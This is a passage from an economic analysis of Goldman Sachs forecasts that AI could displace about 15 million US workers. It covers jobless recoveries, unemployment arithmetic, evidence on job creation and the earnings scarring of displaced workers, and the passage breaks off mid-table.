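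Across the 17 countries, recoveries did not become significantly more jobless after 1985. Output recovered more slowly than before, but growth in hours worked didn't slow by much more. Routine industries didn't fall significantly behind in recoveries either. For an industry one standard deviation more routine than average, which is more routine than roughly five in six industries, growth in hours in the first year of a recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points after 1985 relative to less routine industries. The standard error was also 0.3, so the true change could easily be zero.

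In the US, by contrast, the same comparison gave −2.0 points, with a standard error of 0.8. This supports Jaimovich and Siu, but the US industry data start in 1977 and so cover only a few recessions. When Graetz and Michaels looked at workers' education instead, they found no sign that recent US recessions had been especially bad for middle-skill workers in routine industries, the group that should have been hurt if the technological explanation were right.

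Graetz and Michaels's measure could miss changes in occupations within an industry. If a supermarket chain replaces 50 cashiers with 50 delivery planners, the hours worked in retail don't change, although a routine occupation has shrunk. Jaimovich and Siu looked at occupations directly, so both studies can be right about what they measured. Another of Graetz and Michaels's results is harder to explain away. If companies saved up their automation for recessions, recoveries in routine industries should have become especially slow in the countries where those industries declined most over the long run, but they had not.

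One possible reason the US is an exception is that American companies use information technology differently. Graetz and Michaels also point to research on policies and institutions. The government has extended unemployment benefits during recessions, which may lead people to hold out for better pay. The decline of unions may also have made it easier for companies to replace workers in a slump.

The explanation based on unions complements the one based on technology. A German and an American manufacturer might install the same machines, but the American one might find it much easier to dismiss the workers those machines replace when orders fall. If so, Briggs's warning about recessions applies more to the US than to the other developed economies covered by his 15% forecast.

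Another possibility is that routine workers happen to work in volatile industries. Foote and Ryan's *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle* found in 2012 that US recessions hit workers of all skill levels together, including the highly skilled workers whom polarization is supposed to favor. A later version found that employment in middle-skill occupations had always risen and fallen more with the economy, partly because so many middle-skill workers are in volatile industries. When a housing bust stops construction, for example, carpenters lose their jobs even though no machine has taken over any of their work.

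The international data support the same conclusion. Before 1986, hours in an industry one standard deviation more routine than average fell by about 0.7 points more in a recession year. After 1985, the extra fall was about 0.5 points. Routine industries were already losing more hours in recessions in the 1970s, when most companies had few computers, and cheap computing didn't make the difference any larger.

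Volatility alone can't explain why routine jobs lost in recessions don't return, because a volatile industry should rehire people as quickly as it dismissed them. Other possible causes include technology and foreign competition, especially for factory jobs after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Technology probably explains a good part of the permanent loss of routine jobs in the US. There is much weaker evidence that recessions prompt companies to adopt it, and little sign of this outside the US.

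### Goldman's earlier argument about jobless growth

Goldman connected AI to recessions a year before Briggs's note. On 13 October 2025, its US economists David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei wrote that modest job growth alongside strong output growth would probably be normal "to some degree" in the coming years. Lichtenberg (2025) reported their argument as "jobless growth" in *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*.

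Their forecast combines two causes that affect workers very differently: AI, which lets companies produce more with the same staff, and an aging population and lower immigration, which leave companies with fewer people to hire. If the US workforce grows by only 0.2% a year, the economy needs about 28,000 new jobs a month to keep everyone in work. Job growth that low would look alarming compared with past figures, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone was struggling to find a job.

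Mericle and Mei saw signs of weakness that slow workforce growth can't fully explain. Employment outside health care had been falling in recent months. The share of executives who mentioned AI and employment together on calls with investors had reached a record. AI seemed to be hurting the prospects of young technology workers, though its effect on the whole economy was still small.

They warned that the full effect of AI on jobs might not become apparent until a recession. They cited the explanation that companies use recessions to "restructure and streamline their workforce", and thought this most likely when a recession follows a productivity boom in which companies hired too many people. Their example was the recovery after 2001, when productivity kept rising quickly and output grew again well before employment did.

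The example is hard to interpret because its figures fit two explanations. If companies hired too many people in the boom, they would have dismissed some of them in the bust even without new technology, and output per worker would have risen because those workers hadn't been needed. The same figures would also fit companies that were finally making use of the computers they had bought in the 1990s. US employers also hired heavily after the pandemic, so the next recession could be just as hard to interpret.

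Lichtenberg points out that two Goldman teams reached the same conclusion a year apart. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent studies would be, because both teams relied on the same few US recessions, and Mericle and Mei also drew on the work of Briggs's team. Briggs added the measurements across industries and occupations.

### Whether AI would follow the same pattern

AI can now do many jobs that economists classify as non-routine, such as programming and some legal work. Until recently, nobody could write down the rules for drafting a contract or finding a bug in enough detail for a machine to follow. Law firms and software companies also laid people off in past recessions, but employment in these kinds of jobs did not step down with each recession.

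Historical evidence therefore neither confirms nor rules out that AI will cause one. Foote and Ryan found that highly skilled workers suffered in recessions, particularly the last two they studied. Such losses would become permanent if, by the time business recovered, AI were good enough for a law firm to take on new cases without rehiring its junior lawyers. The reasons for waiting also apply to work that isn't routine, so the insurer in the earlier example would make the same calculation for its lawyers as for its claims clerks.

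Hershbein and Kahn's results suggest a less drastic outcome. After 2009, employers in hard-hit areas still advertised for office workers, but wanted more skilled ones. A consulting firm might likewise come out of the next recession with fewer junior analysts and more people who can direct AI systems and check their results. That would suit many experienced employees but hurt people just out of college, who have already had more trouble getting hired in the occupations most exposed to AI.

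The case for waiting is also weaker with AI than with earlier technology. A company can subscribe to an AI service for each employee and try it for a month, without buying machines or closing a department. If reorganizing costs little, companies have less reason to save it for a recession. Waiting may also hurt a company more than it used to. A bank that in 1985 put off buying computers for three years would have found somewhat better computers and competitors that were only a little ahead. AI has improved so fast that a software company that waited as long could lose its customers to a rival with a tenth of the staff. In industries like that, large job losses could come during an expansion.

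Much also depends on when the next recession comes. In its 2027 outlook, Goldman forecasts US economic growth of 2.4%. Most US establishments don't yet use AI in their regular work, so if a recession did come in 2027, most companies would have little AI in place to do the work of the people they laid off. They would have to rehire many of them or start automating when money was short. If the recession came in 2032, far more companies would be in the position of the accounting firm that already knows eight people can do the work of ten.

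Sudden layoffs would also be harder on workers than the same number spread over many years. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* quotes Hershbein and Kahn, who drew this conclusion from the years after 2008. When change comes in recessions, many people's skills lose value at the same time. If a city's employers dismiss 200 bookkeepers a year for ten years, a local college can retrain them in classes of ordinary size. If they instead dismiss all 2,000 over two recession years, the college has five times as many students to place each year, when few employers are hiring.

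## Converting displaced workers into an unemployment rate

If AI displaces 15 million US workers over ten years, the effect on unemployment depends mostly on how long each of them takes to find another job. Briggs's forecast that the unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point in any given year does not rule out a large rise over the decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, at 170.5 million in November. Displacing 15 million workers over ten years means displacing 1.5 million a year, or about 0.9% of the labor force. If none of them ever found work and all of them kept looking, the unemployment rate would still rise by less than one point a year, but after ten years it would be almost nine points higher.

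Briggs expects nothing like that, because he thinks displaced workers will find new jobs. But his yearly limit would still apply if they didn't, so the total rise in unemployment would be a more useful number.

### From job losses to unemployment

A simple formula gives the number of displaced workers who are unemployed at any one time:

unemployed displaced workers = workers displaced each month × months each spends looking for work

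If each of the 125,000 people displaced in an average month took four months to find a new job, the number of displaced workers without jobs would reach 500,000 and then stop growing, because as many people would find jobs each month as lost them. Unemployment would rise from November's 4.0% to about 4.3% and stay there until the displacement ended.

Unemployment now lasts roughly four months. In November, 1.9 million of the 6.9 million unemployed had been out of work for less than five weeks. If about 1.9 million people become unemployed every five weeks and the total stays the same, the average person is unemployed for 18 weeks. Some of them stop looking before they find a job, so finding one probably takes longer. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers aged 35 and over need about five extra weeks.

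The table shows how many percentage points 15 million displacements would add to the unemployment rate, depending on how fast companies adopt AI and how long displaced workers search for jobs.

| Adoption period | Displaced each month | 4-month search | Five weeks longer | 8-month search | 12-month search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 125,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 years | 250,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
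| 3 years | 417,000 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Halving the adoption period has the same effect on the unemployment rate as doubling the time displaced workers spend looking for work. Faster adoption would probably also lengthen job searches, since more people would be competing for the same vacancies, so searches are unlikely to last only four months if the transition takes three years.

A second estimate uses Goldman's historical ratio and requires no assumption about how long displaced workers search for jobs. Each 1% productivity gain from technology has raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at the peak of the effect. A 15% gain spread over ten years is about 1.5% a year, which implies a rise of 0.45 to 0.6 points. If adoption takes five years, the gain is 3% a year and the rise is 0.9 to 1.2 points. If it takes three years, the gain is 5% a year and the rise is 1.5 to 2.0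 points.

These figures are probably a little low. The effect takes about two years to fade, so from the second year on, some of the previous year's unemployment is still there. If half of it remained after one year and none after two, the ten-year estimate would be 0.7 to 0.9 points and the three-year estimate 2.3 to 3.0.

Even without that correction, the second method gives higher unemployment than the first does with four-month searches. The two would match if displaced workers searched for six to eight months. Part of the difference may come from slower hiring, which only the historical ratio includes. When companies hire less, new graduates who never lost a job also stay unemployed, and everyone's search takes longer.

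### Goldman's published peaks

Goldman's own estimates are close to the second method's result. In August 2025, Goldman Sachs expected the unemployment rate to rise by half a point, which is about what its ratio of 0.3 gives for a 1.5% yearly gain. In January 2026, Briggs and Dong estimated a peak rise of about 0.6 points, as Edwards reported, and Goldman Sachs repeated that figure in March.

Both peaks date from when Goldman expected AI to displace 6–7% of workers. The October ratios still imply a peak of up to about 0.6 points. Raising that to about 0.8 points in proportion to the newer 9% estimate would probably be a mistake, because the 9% came from a different way of counting job losses, which doesn't itself add to unemployment.

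Companies are unlikely to spread their job cuts evenly over ten years. If they displaced 250,000 people a month in the busiest year, twice the average, unemployment would reach that peak with four-month searches instead of eight-month ones.

Goldman also published worse scenarios in January. According to *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse*, the unemployment rate would rise by about 1.2 percentage points if companies adopted AI faster or if AI displaced more workers than past technologies did. If both happened, it would rise by 2.4 points, or about four million people. That would take the rate from 4.0% to 6.4%, a rise about half as large as in the 2007–2009 recession. Each change doubles the effect, so faster adoption probably means adoption in about five years.

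None of these estimates account for displaced workers who stop looking for work. If three in ten stopped immediately, the ten-year case with four-month job searches would add 0.2 percentage points to the unemployment rate instead of 0.3. The increase would be smaller only because 4.5 million people had left the labor force over the decade.

The unemployment rate is weak evidence on its own because it can fall without any increase in employment. Between November 2025 and November 2026, it fell from 4.5% to 4.0% even though about 120,000 fewer people had jobs, because the labor force shrank by a million. Retirement and lower immigration may account for much of the drop in the labor force, so it isn't evidence of AI displacement.

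### Job creation and destruction

Job searches stay short only if there are enough jobs to find. Briggs is confident there will be because, by his figures, the US creates around 30 million jobs and destroys 29 million each year, so a 5% increase in job creation would be enough.

Official data support the 30 million figure. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), private employers created 30.4 million jobs and eliminated 30.1 million in the four quarters to March 2026. But the net gain was only about 290,000, compared with one million in Briggs's round figures. If AI had eliminated another 1.5 million jobs that year and job creation hadn't increased, the private sector would have had a net loss of 1.2 million jobs.

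The bureau counts only the net change at each workplace from one quarter to the next, and leaves out government workers and the self-employed.

Many of these jobs aren't new in the ordinary sense. A beach restaurant that hires ten people every spring and lets them go every autumn counts as creating and destroying ten jobs a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual Business Employment Dynamics Data* compare one March with the next, so they exclude the restaurant's summer jobs and give smaller totals. If employers created, say, 15 million jobs a year by that measure, an extra 1.5 million would be a 10% increase instead of 5%.

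A 5% increase in job creation is small compared with normal variation; job creation fell by 6% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. But employers would have to sustain the increase for as long as the displacement lasted. If the transition took five years, they would have to create 10% more jobs, and if it took three, 17% more.

New businesses are unlikely to provide most of the extra jobs. In the first quarter of 2026, 323,000 new workplaces accounted for 949,000 jobs, or about 3.8 million a year at that pace. New workplaces would have to create 40% more jobs to add 1.5 million, so existing employers would have to provide much of the growth.

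A displaced bookkeeper can take a job that somebody else has left, so she doesn't necessarily need a newly created one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 63.0 million hires in 2025, and 38.0 million people quit their jobs that year, according to a summary of the data by the financial news site investingLive. The 1.5 million people whom AI might displace each year equal only 2.4% of those hires. The bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) lists 7.7 million job openings in October 2026, compared with 7.1 million unemployed people.

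These figures are a good reason to expect many displaced workers to find jobs quickly. But high turnover doesn't add to the total number of jobs, so if the bookkeeper takes a post that would have gone to a new graduate, the graduate has to keep looking.

### Where the 60% and 85% come from

Goldman Sachs's main evidence that AI will create enough new jobs is that about 60% of US workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. It concluded from this that technology had created more than 85% of the jobs added since then. For every 100 jobs today, there were about 29 in 1940, so 71 have been added. Sixty of the 100 are in new occupations, and 60 is about 85% of 71.

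This calculation describes the jobs people do, but it doesn't explain why there are enough jobs for them. The US population has more than doubled since 1940, and many of the additional people would presumably have worked in old occupations if nobody had invented new ones.

The 60% comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which studied the job titles that Americans write on census forms. Census Bureau clerks sort these answers using an index of about 35,000 titles. When clerks keep seeing a title that doesn't fit, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The four economists compared each decade's index with the previous one to find new titles, and left out those that were only rewordings, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed.

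The phrase "occupations that didn't exist in 1940" overstates what Autor and colleagues found, because a new title in the index is a much smaller change than a new occupation. The Census Bureau added "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "sommelier" in 2010, but people already did both jobs, in numbers too small for the bureau to list. Other new titles are specialties within an old profession, such as pediatric orthodontist.

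They also had to estimate how many people hold the new titles, because the Census Bureau doesn't publish a count for each one. They assumed that if 60% of the titles in an occupation were new, 60% of its workers did new work. Suppose an occupation has one million workers and ten titles, six of them new. They would count 600,000 workers as doing new work, even if 900,000 of the million held a single old title.

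Autor and colleagues call the estimate approximate. When they checked the method against individual census answers from 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more people in new work, but the number of people rose less than proportionally. That suggests the method may exaggerate differences between occupations, and perhaps the total. But titles that nobody uses any more often stay in the index, which makes the new share look smaller.

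A later study by the same economists used people's own descriptions of their jobs. The Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary published at MIT, reports that 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. This doesn't refute the 60%, because the starting dates differ, but the 60% is probably too high. For both figures to be right, job titles introduced between 1940 and 1970 would have to account for about 42% of today's workers, more than twice the share of everything introduced later.

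The word "technology" in Goldman's 85% is also hard to justify. Autor and colleagues found that many new job titles, including tattooer, hypnotherapist and conference planner, had no direct technological origin. They attribute these to changes in taste, income and population. Briggs could answer that technology made people richer, and richer people pay for such services. In March, Goldman Sachs gave a similar explanation for the million Americans who work in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching. But by that reasoning, almost any job that economic growth makes possible would count as created by technology.

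### Automation and new work since 1980

Autor and colleagues also compared the text of US patents with job descriptions to test which technologies create new work. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled a worker's tasks. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing, for example, resembled the work of mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails fell into this group and gave nail technicians something new to sell.

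Occupations with more augmentation gained new job titles and more workers. Automation reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. To test whether the inventions caused these changes, the economists used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and got similar results.

Automation reduced employment more strongly between 1980 and 2018 than between 1940 and 1980, while the benefit from augmentation didn't grow. In a summary of the paper, Autor and colleagues write that this "tentatively suggests automation may be pulling ahead". They warn that their patent measures aren't precise enough for a definitive conclusion.

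This weakens Briggs's argument, because the 85% covers the whole period since 1940, including the decades when new work was most plentiful. It also means that automation doesn't necessarily create new jobs. If companies use AI mainly to do existing tasks more cheaply, the new work has to come from elsewhere, such as new products or higher spending.

Higher spending may not reach the occupations that are losing jobs. Autor and colleagues found that occupations exposed to Chinese import competition gained fewer new job titles after 1990, so weak demand reduced new specialties as well as existing jobs. Occupations that benefited from an aging population gained more. AI could produce a similar split, with plenty of new work in health care and very little in the offices that are losing staff.

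### Whether new jobs will be enough

Acemoglu accepts that new tasks and occupations account for much of the job growth of the past 80 years, but he cites an uneven record to argue that no economic law makes job creation match job destruction. He told Goldman Sachs that creation outpaced destruction in the 1950s, 1960s and early 1970s, and wages rose even faster than productivity. Since the late 1970s, he argues, creation has mostly fallen behind. The share of men without a college degree who have a job has dropped considerably, and wages for workers without degrees have stagnated or fallen.

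The unemployment rate hardly reflects this decline. In November 2026 it was only 3.8% for people aged 25 and over who had finished high school but not gone to college, partly because the rate leaves out everyone who has stopped looking for work.

Goldman finds that technology's effect on unemployment fades after about two years. That could happen because displaced workers find jobs or because they stop looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed. Goldman's separate count of job losses doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show how many people find new work.

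Acemoglu's evidence doesn't isolate automation either. Imports from China also eliminated many factory jobs held by men without degrees, and total US employment kept growing. His argument is strongest as a warning that the new jobs may not go to the people who lost the old ones. The Stone Center reports that recent new work for people without degrees is mostly in health and personal services, and tends to pay less than the factory and clerical jobs that were new in earlier decades. People under 30 are the most likely to hold new kinds of jobs, and people aged 55 to 64 are the least likely.

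Briggs answers, in a separate interview for the same podcast episode, that predictions of permanent job loss ignore job creation, and that technology has always led to new work. According to figures he and Dong gave in January, which Edwards quotes, more than six million Americans work in computer occupations that didn't exist 30 to 40 years ago, and another eight to nine million have jobs that depend on the gig economy, online shopping, content creation or video games. Together that's about 15 million jobs, which took decades to appear. Briggs expects AI to displace as many workers in ten years.

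Construction for AI creates jobs sooner, but in smaller numbers. Evan Tylenda, another Goldman analyst, expects growing power demand to require about 500,000 more US workers by 2030. That is a third of the number AI would displace in one average year. Tylenda also doubts displaced office workers are well suited to such jobs.

Briggs agrees that timing is the weak point, telling Goldman Sachs that the "bigger question" was whether job creation would speed up fast enough. He and Acemoglu are therefore closer than their interviews suggest, since total employment could recover as Briggs expects while clerks in their fifties do as badly as factory workers did after 1980. Eighty years of growing employment are good evidence that the economy doesn't run out of work when machines take over old tasks, but much weaker evidence that new work appears within a few years or goes to the people who need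 it.

### What would make displacement permanent

Goldman's Briggs and Dong doubt that unemployment would rise permanently "as long as human labor maintains a competitive advantage" in some kinds of production, according to *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse*. Human labor has always kept such an advantage in the past. When solar panels became common, for example, people had to learn to install them because no machine could. But if AI, with robots for physical work, could learn each new task as soon as people thought of it, and do it more cheaply than people could, new tasks would stop creating jobs.

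Edwards cites the economist Wassily Leontief, who suggested in 1983 that machines could replace human workers as they had replaced horses. The US now has six to seven million horses, about a third as many as at the start of the 20th century. New industries kept appearing after the tractor and the truck, but they had little use for horses because machines could do the new work too.

AI could have this effect without being better than people at everything, because employers also compare costs. Average private-sector pay was $38.10 an hour in November 2026. If AI could do an office job equally well for $3 an hour, a person would have to accept about $3 an hour to compete, which few Americans could live on. A shortage of computing power might keep AI's price above that, and customers might pay extra for a human nurse or teacher. Either would preserve some jobs, but not necessarily enough for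 everyone.

Unemployment could also stay high without a shortage of jobs. In the calculations above, the extra unemployment disappears once companies have finished adopting AI. If AI kept improving and continued to displace 417,000 people a month, unemployment would stay one percentage point higher if they took four months to find work, and almost three points higher if they took a year. A worker who took a year to find each new job and lost it to AI four years later would spend a fifth of her working life unemployed.

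## What happens to workers who lose jobs to technology

Displaced workers who find new jobs quickly may still earn less than before, or lose the new job within months. Goldman's economists studied displaced workers in two notes in 2026. The first, by Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels (6 April), covers people who lost jobs to earlier technologies, and the second, by Mei (29 October), covers people who have recently lost jobs exposed to AI.

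### Four decades of displaced workers

Mei and Rindels first identified the occupations in which technology had caused the steepest falls in employment in each decade since 1980, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*. They then traced the careers of people who had lost jobs in those occupations. Their data came from the National Longitudinal Surveys, in which interviewers return to the same people over many years. The sample included more than 20,000 people from two generations, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s.

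They compared workers who lost jobs to technology with people who lost jobs in more stable occupations, to see how losing a job to technology differs from other job loss. They also compared the same workers with people who had never been displaced, to measure the full effect of losing a job to technology.

Workers from the disrupted occupations took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers. Their new jobs paid over 3% less after inflation, while people from stable occupations had "negligible losses", wrote Mei (quoted in HR Grapevine, 2026). Their pay fell mainly because they moved down to more routine jobs that involved less analysis and less dealing with people. A waiter whose restaurant closes can do the same work at another restaurant, but a typist who lost her job to word processors had a harder time because other offices were buying them too.

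Over the ten years after they lost their jobs, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. The table applies these gaps to three people who each started at $50,000, using an invented figure of 15% growth for the first.

| | Real earnings growth over ten years | Earnings in year ten |
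|---|---|---|
| Never displaced | 15% | $57,500 |
| Displaced from a stable occupation | 10% | $55,000 |
| Displaced by technology | 5% | $52,500 |

About half of the loss comes from losing a job at all, and the other half from losing it to technology. If the pay gap between a worker who kept their job and one who lost it to technology started at $1,500 a year and widened steadily to $5,000, the displaced worker would lose about $32,500 over the decade, or roughly eight months' pay. Most of that would come in later years, so a study that compared only the old salary with the new one would miss it.

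Besides earning less, people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later. They were also less likely to be married at any given age.

Recessions widened the gap between workers displaced by technology and other displaced workers. Workers displaced by technology usually spent an extra month unemployed, and a recession added about three weeks to that. Their added risks of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labor force each rose by five percentage points. These figures exclude the harm a recession does to everyone who loses a job. If Briggs is right that companies will make most of their AI-related cuts when the economy slows, many of the people he expects AI to displace will lose their jobs when it is hardest to recover.

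The April study covers workers close to retirement less well. Someone born in 1960 who lost a job at 58 won't reach the tenth year after the loss until 2028, and the younger generation is still in its forties. The ten-year losses therefore mainly reflect people displaced in early or mid-career.

### Comparison with other research on job loss

The earnings losses Goldman estimates look small beside the best-known independent estimates. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania administrative records to follow workers who left an employer during a mass layoff after at least six years there. Their long-term earnings losses averaged 25% a year. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) studied men across the US who had been in their jobs for at least three years. Over the two decades after a mass layoff, they lost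 the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8%.

The difference arises mostly because both of these studies left out people who had only recently started their jobs, who make up more than half of all displaced workers. A machinist with 15 years at one plant is paid partly for knowledge of that plant, which no other employer will pay for. Mass layoffs also put many people with the same skills on the local job market at once. Goldman's average would therefore be a poor guide for a 50-year-old claims processor who has worked for the same insurer since college and could easily lose several times as much.

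The independent evidence on technology's role is closer to Goldman's. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska (2023) used online job advertisements to measure how the skills required in each occupation had changed. They attributed 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lacked the new skills moved to lower-paying occupations that still used their old ones, much like the downward move Mei and Rindels describe.

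On average, workers in a shrinking occupation lose much less than those who are forced out of it. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), Per-Anders Edin, Tiernan Evans and colleagues followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 and found that occupational decline reduced their total earnings by no more than 2% to 5% on average. The lowest earners in each occupation lost as much as 8% to 11%. Many workers evidently kept their jobs or left before they were forced out. Sweden spends heavily on retraining, so American workers may do worse.

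### Workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025

In his October note, Mei found that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their jobs. He called these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies.

Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger group also had fewer temporary jobs along the way, and fewer of them held a second job alongside the new one. Lichtenberg reports that the older group's new jobs also tended to be exposed to AI, so some of these workers may lose their jobs again.

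Displaced workers understandably look for work they already know how to do. An accounts clerk with 20 years' experience will probably get the best offer from another accounts department. But if that department installs the same software two years later, she will be older and looking for work again. Mei and Rindels found that, for workers displaced by earlier waves of technology, the risk of another spell of unemployment stayed high for years.

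### The survey behind the October figures

Mei's data come from the Displaced Worker Survey, which the Labor Department has sponsored every two years since 1984 as a supplement to its monthly household survey. Interviewers ask adults aged 20 and over whether they lost a job in the previous three calendar years, and then about the old job, the time without work and any new job. The January 2026 survey covered 2023 to 2025. Mei combined its answers with those from earlier rounds to get a sample of more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs since 2016.

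The survey counts people as displaced if their workplace closed or moved, there wasn't enough work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift. The possible answers listed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Technical Note* don't include AI or any other technology, so Mei had to classify people by the job they lost rather than the reason they lost it. A programmer whose startup ran out of money counts as displaced from an AI-exposed job even if AI had nothing to do with it. A freelance translator whose clients have all switched to AI doesn't count, because the survey leaves out the self-employed.

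The most serious weakness in the October results is that many exposed jobs are in software and other industries that hired too many people after the pandemic. A programmer looking for work in 2025 could have faced a slow market for that reason alone. Data from 2018 or 2019 could test this. If people from the same occupations also took a month longer than other displaced workers to find work then, AI is probably not the cause.

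The survey also includes few recently displaced people. The *Supporting Statement for Displaced Worker Supplement to the Current Population Survey* gives about 40,000 interviewed households out of 132 million, so each represents around 3,300. At that ratio, the 7.4 million people displaced from 2023 to 2025 would be only about 2,200 people in the sample. Suppose 40% of them lost their jobs in 2025, and a quarter of those had worked in highly exposed occupations. The sample would then have roughly 220 such people, or 110 in each age group if they divide evenly.

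With 220 people, the 10-point difference in unemployment would have a margin of error of about five points either way, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The two-week difference in search time that Mei found between the age groups is less certain. If search times typically differ from the average by 12 weeks, the margin of error for groups this size is nearly three weeks.

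The follow-up is also short. Someone who lost her job in December 2025 had been out of work for only a few weeks when interviewed. Almost nobody displaced in 2025 could have been followed for a full year by then, and interviewers record only the year of the job loss. Mei's figure for unemployment "a year after" must therefore either be approximate in its timing or depend largely on people who lost their jobs earlier.

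A short follow-up probably makes the delay in finding work look too small. Suppose ten people lose exposed jobs in June. Seven find new ones within four months, and three are still looking in January. An average based on the seven shows a quick return to work because it leaves out the three having the most trouble. If Mei calculated search times only for people who had found jobs, the true delay is likely longer than a month.

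The survey answers contain some error because people may be recalling a job they lost almost three years earlier, and one member of a household can answer for another. In January 2024, about 31% of eligible households didn't take part in the monthly survey.

Official data on all displaced workers show little sign of an AI effect. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 66.1% of people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again in January 2026, almost the same share as two years earlier. Office work is among the most exposed to AI, but the rate for sales and office workers was 69.2%, no worse than for other groups. In the information industry, which includes software, the rate rose to 76.8%. However, the share of people displaced from professional occupations who were unemployed rose to 20.4%.

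These figures don't rule out the delay that Mei found. The groups are broad, with shop assistants and bookkeepers both counted as sales and office workers, and someone who finds a job after six months counts the same as someone who finds one after six weeks.

Pay has worsened more clearly. About 49% of those who lost a full-time job and found another earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. Lichtenberg treats this as an early sign of the pay losses that Goldman found in the past. But the figure covers all long-serving displaced workers, whatever their occupation. It also appears to compare wages without adjusting for inflation, in which case fast wage growth in 2021–23 would have helped more people in the earlier survey match their old pay. AI may have contributed to the drop, but the survey can't show how much.

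### Why younger workers recover better

Older workers are less likely to find work again after any kind of job loss. By January 2026, 72.9% of long-serving displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had found work again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those 65 and over. Some of the oldest had retired. If Mei compared his older group with displaced workers of all ages, part of the group's five-week delay is one that older people face after losing any job.

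But Mei and Rindels also found that, among people displaced by technology, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in cumulative earnings over ten years as the rest. These workers changed occupation more readily, and often moved into work that required more analysis, where new technology made them more productive instead of replacing them.

People who had spent less time in their old job also did better, which Mei attributed to their skills being "less occupation-specific and therefore more transferable". For example, two bookkeepers might lose their jobs. One is 27 and earned $45,000, mostly for being careful and good with numbers, so she could start in sales support or data analysis at about the same pay. The other is 54 and earned $70,000 because she knew her employer's accounts and every exception in them. She would start at around $45,000 in a new occupation,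 so it's reasonable for her to hold out for another bookkeeping job, even if there are fewer each year.

The younger bookkeeper also has more to gain from retraining. If a course costs $15,000 in fees and lost wages and raises her pay by $3,000 a year, she recovers the money in five years and benefits for another three decades. The older one would retire soon after recovering the money.

In the April study, people who took a vocational or technical program within three years of losing their job had about two percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. Wallace writes in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment* that they tended to move into more skilled jobs. Some of the difference probably reflects who enrolls, since people with savings and a clear plan are more likely to take a course and would have done better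 than average without it. Even if retraining caused the full two-point gain, that would close only a fifth of the ten-year gap with people who never lost a job.

Mei called younger workers' faster return to work "an encouraging sign", given the fear that AI would mainly hurt recent graduates. The finding is encouraging for young people with a few years of office experience, but it doesn't cover graduates who have never been hired, and AI seems so far to have affected young people mostly by reducing hiring. Young workers who lose a job may also find another quickly partly because employers can see what they did in the last one.

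## Testing the estimate against the labor market of 2025 and 2026

If AI displaced 15 million US workers evenly over ten years, about 125,000 people a month would have to leave their jobs. Goldman's figures for 2025 and 2026 are far lower, between about 5,000 and 25,000 jobs a month. The gap is hard to interpret because none of these figures counts displaced workers the way the 9% estimate does.

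### What Goldman's monthly figures count

The most detailed figure comes from Elsie Peng, the Goldman economist who also studied computers and productivity. Most measures of AI exposure don't distinguish between jobs AI is likely to take over and jobs where it is likely to help the worker. Peng separated the two by combining Goldman's displacement score with an International Monetary Fund index that rates how well AI complements each kind of worker. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, for example, but AI is more likely to assist designers because they have to visit sites and handle loosely defined tasks.

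Goldman Sachs published her results in April 2026 in *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt*. She estimated that AI had reduced US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. Occupations where AI assists workers gained about 9,000 jobs a month, which implies that those where it replaces workers lost about 25,000. Peng also estimated that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. The two results are consistent, since 16,000 jobs a month is 192,000 a year, or 0.11% of the labor force.

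Goldman has a second model that covers only the industries AI affects. It put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June, as Lichtenberg reports, and Briggs's October figure was about 10,000. The bank also counts layoffs that companies attribute to AI. It found 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month.

| Figure | Jobs or people a month | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
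| The 15 million, spread evenly | 125,000 | People who have to leave their jobs |
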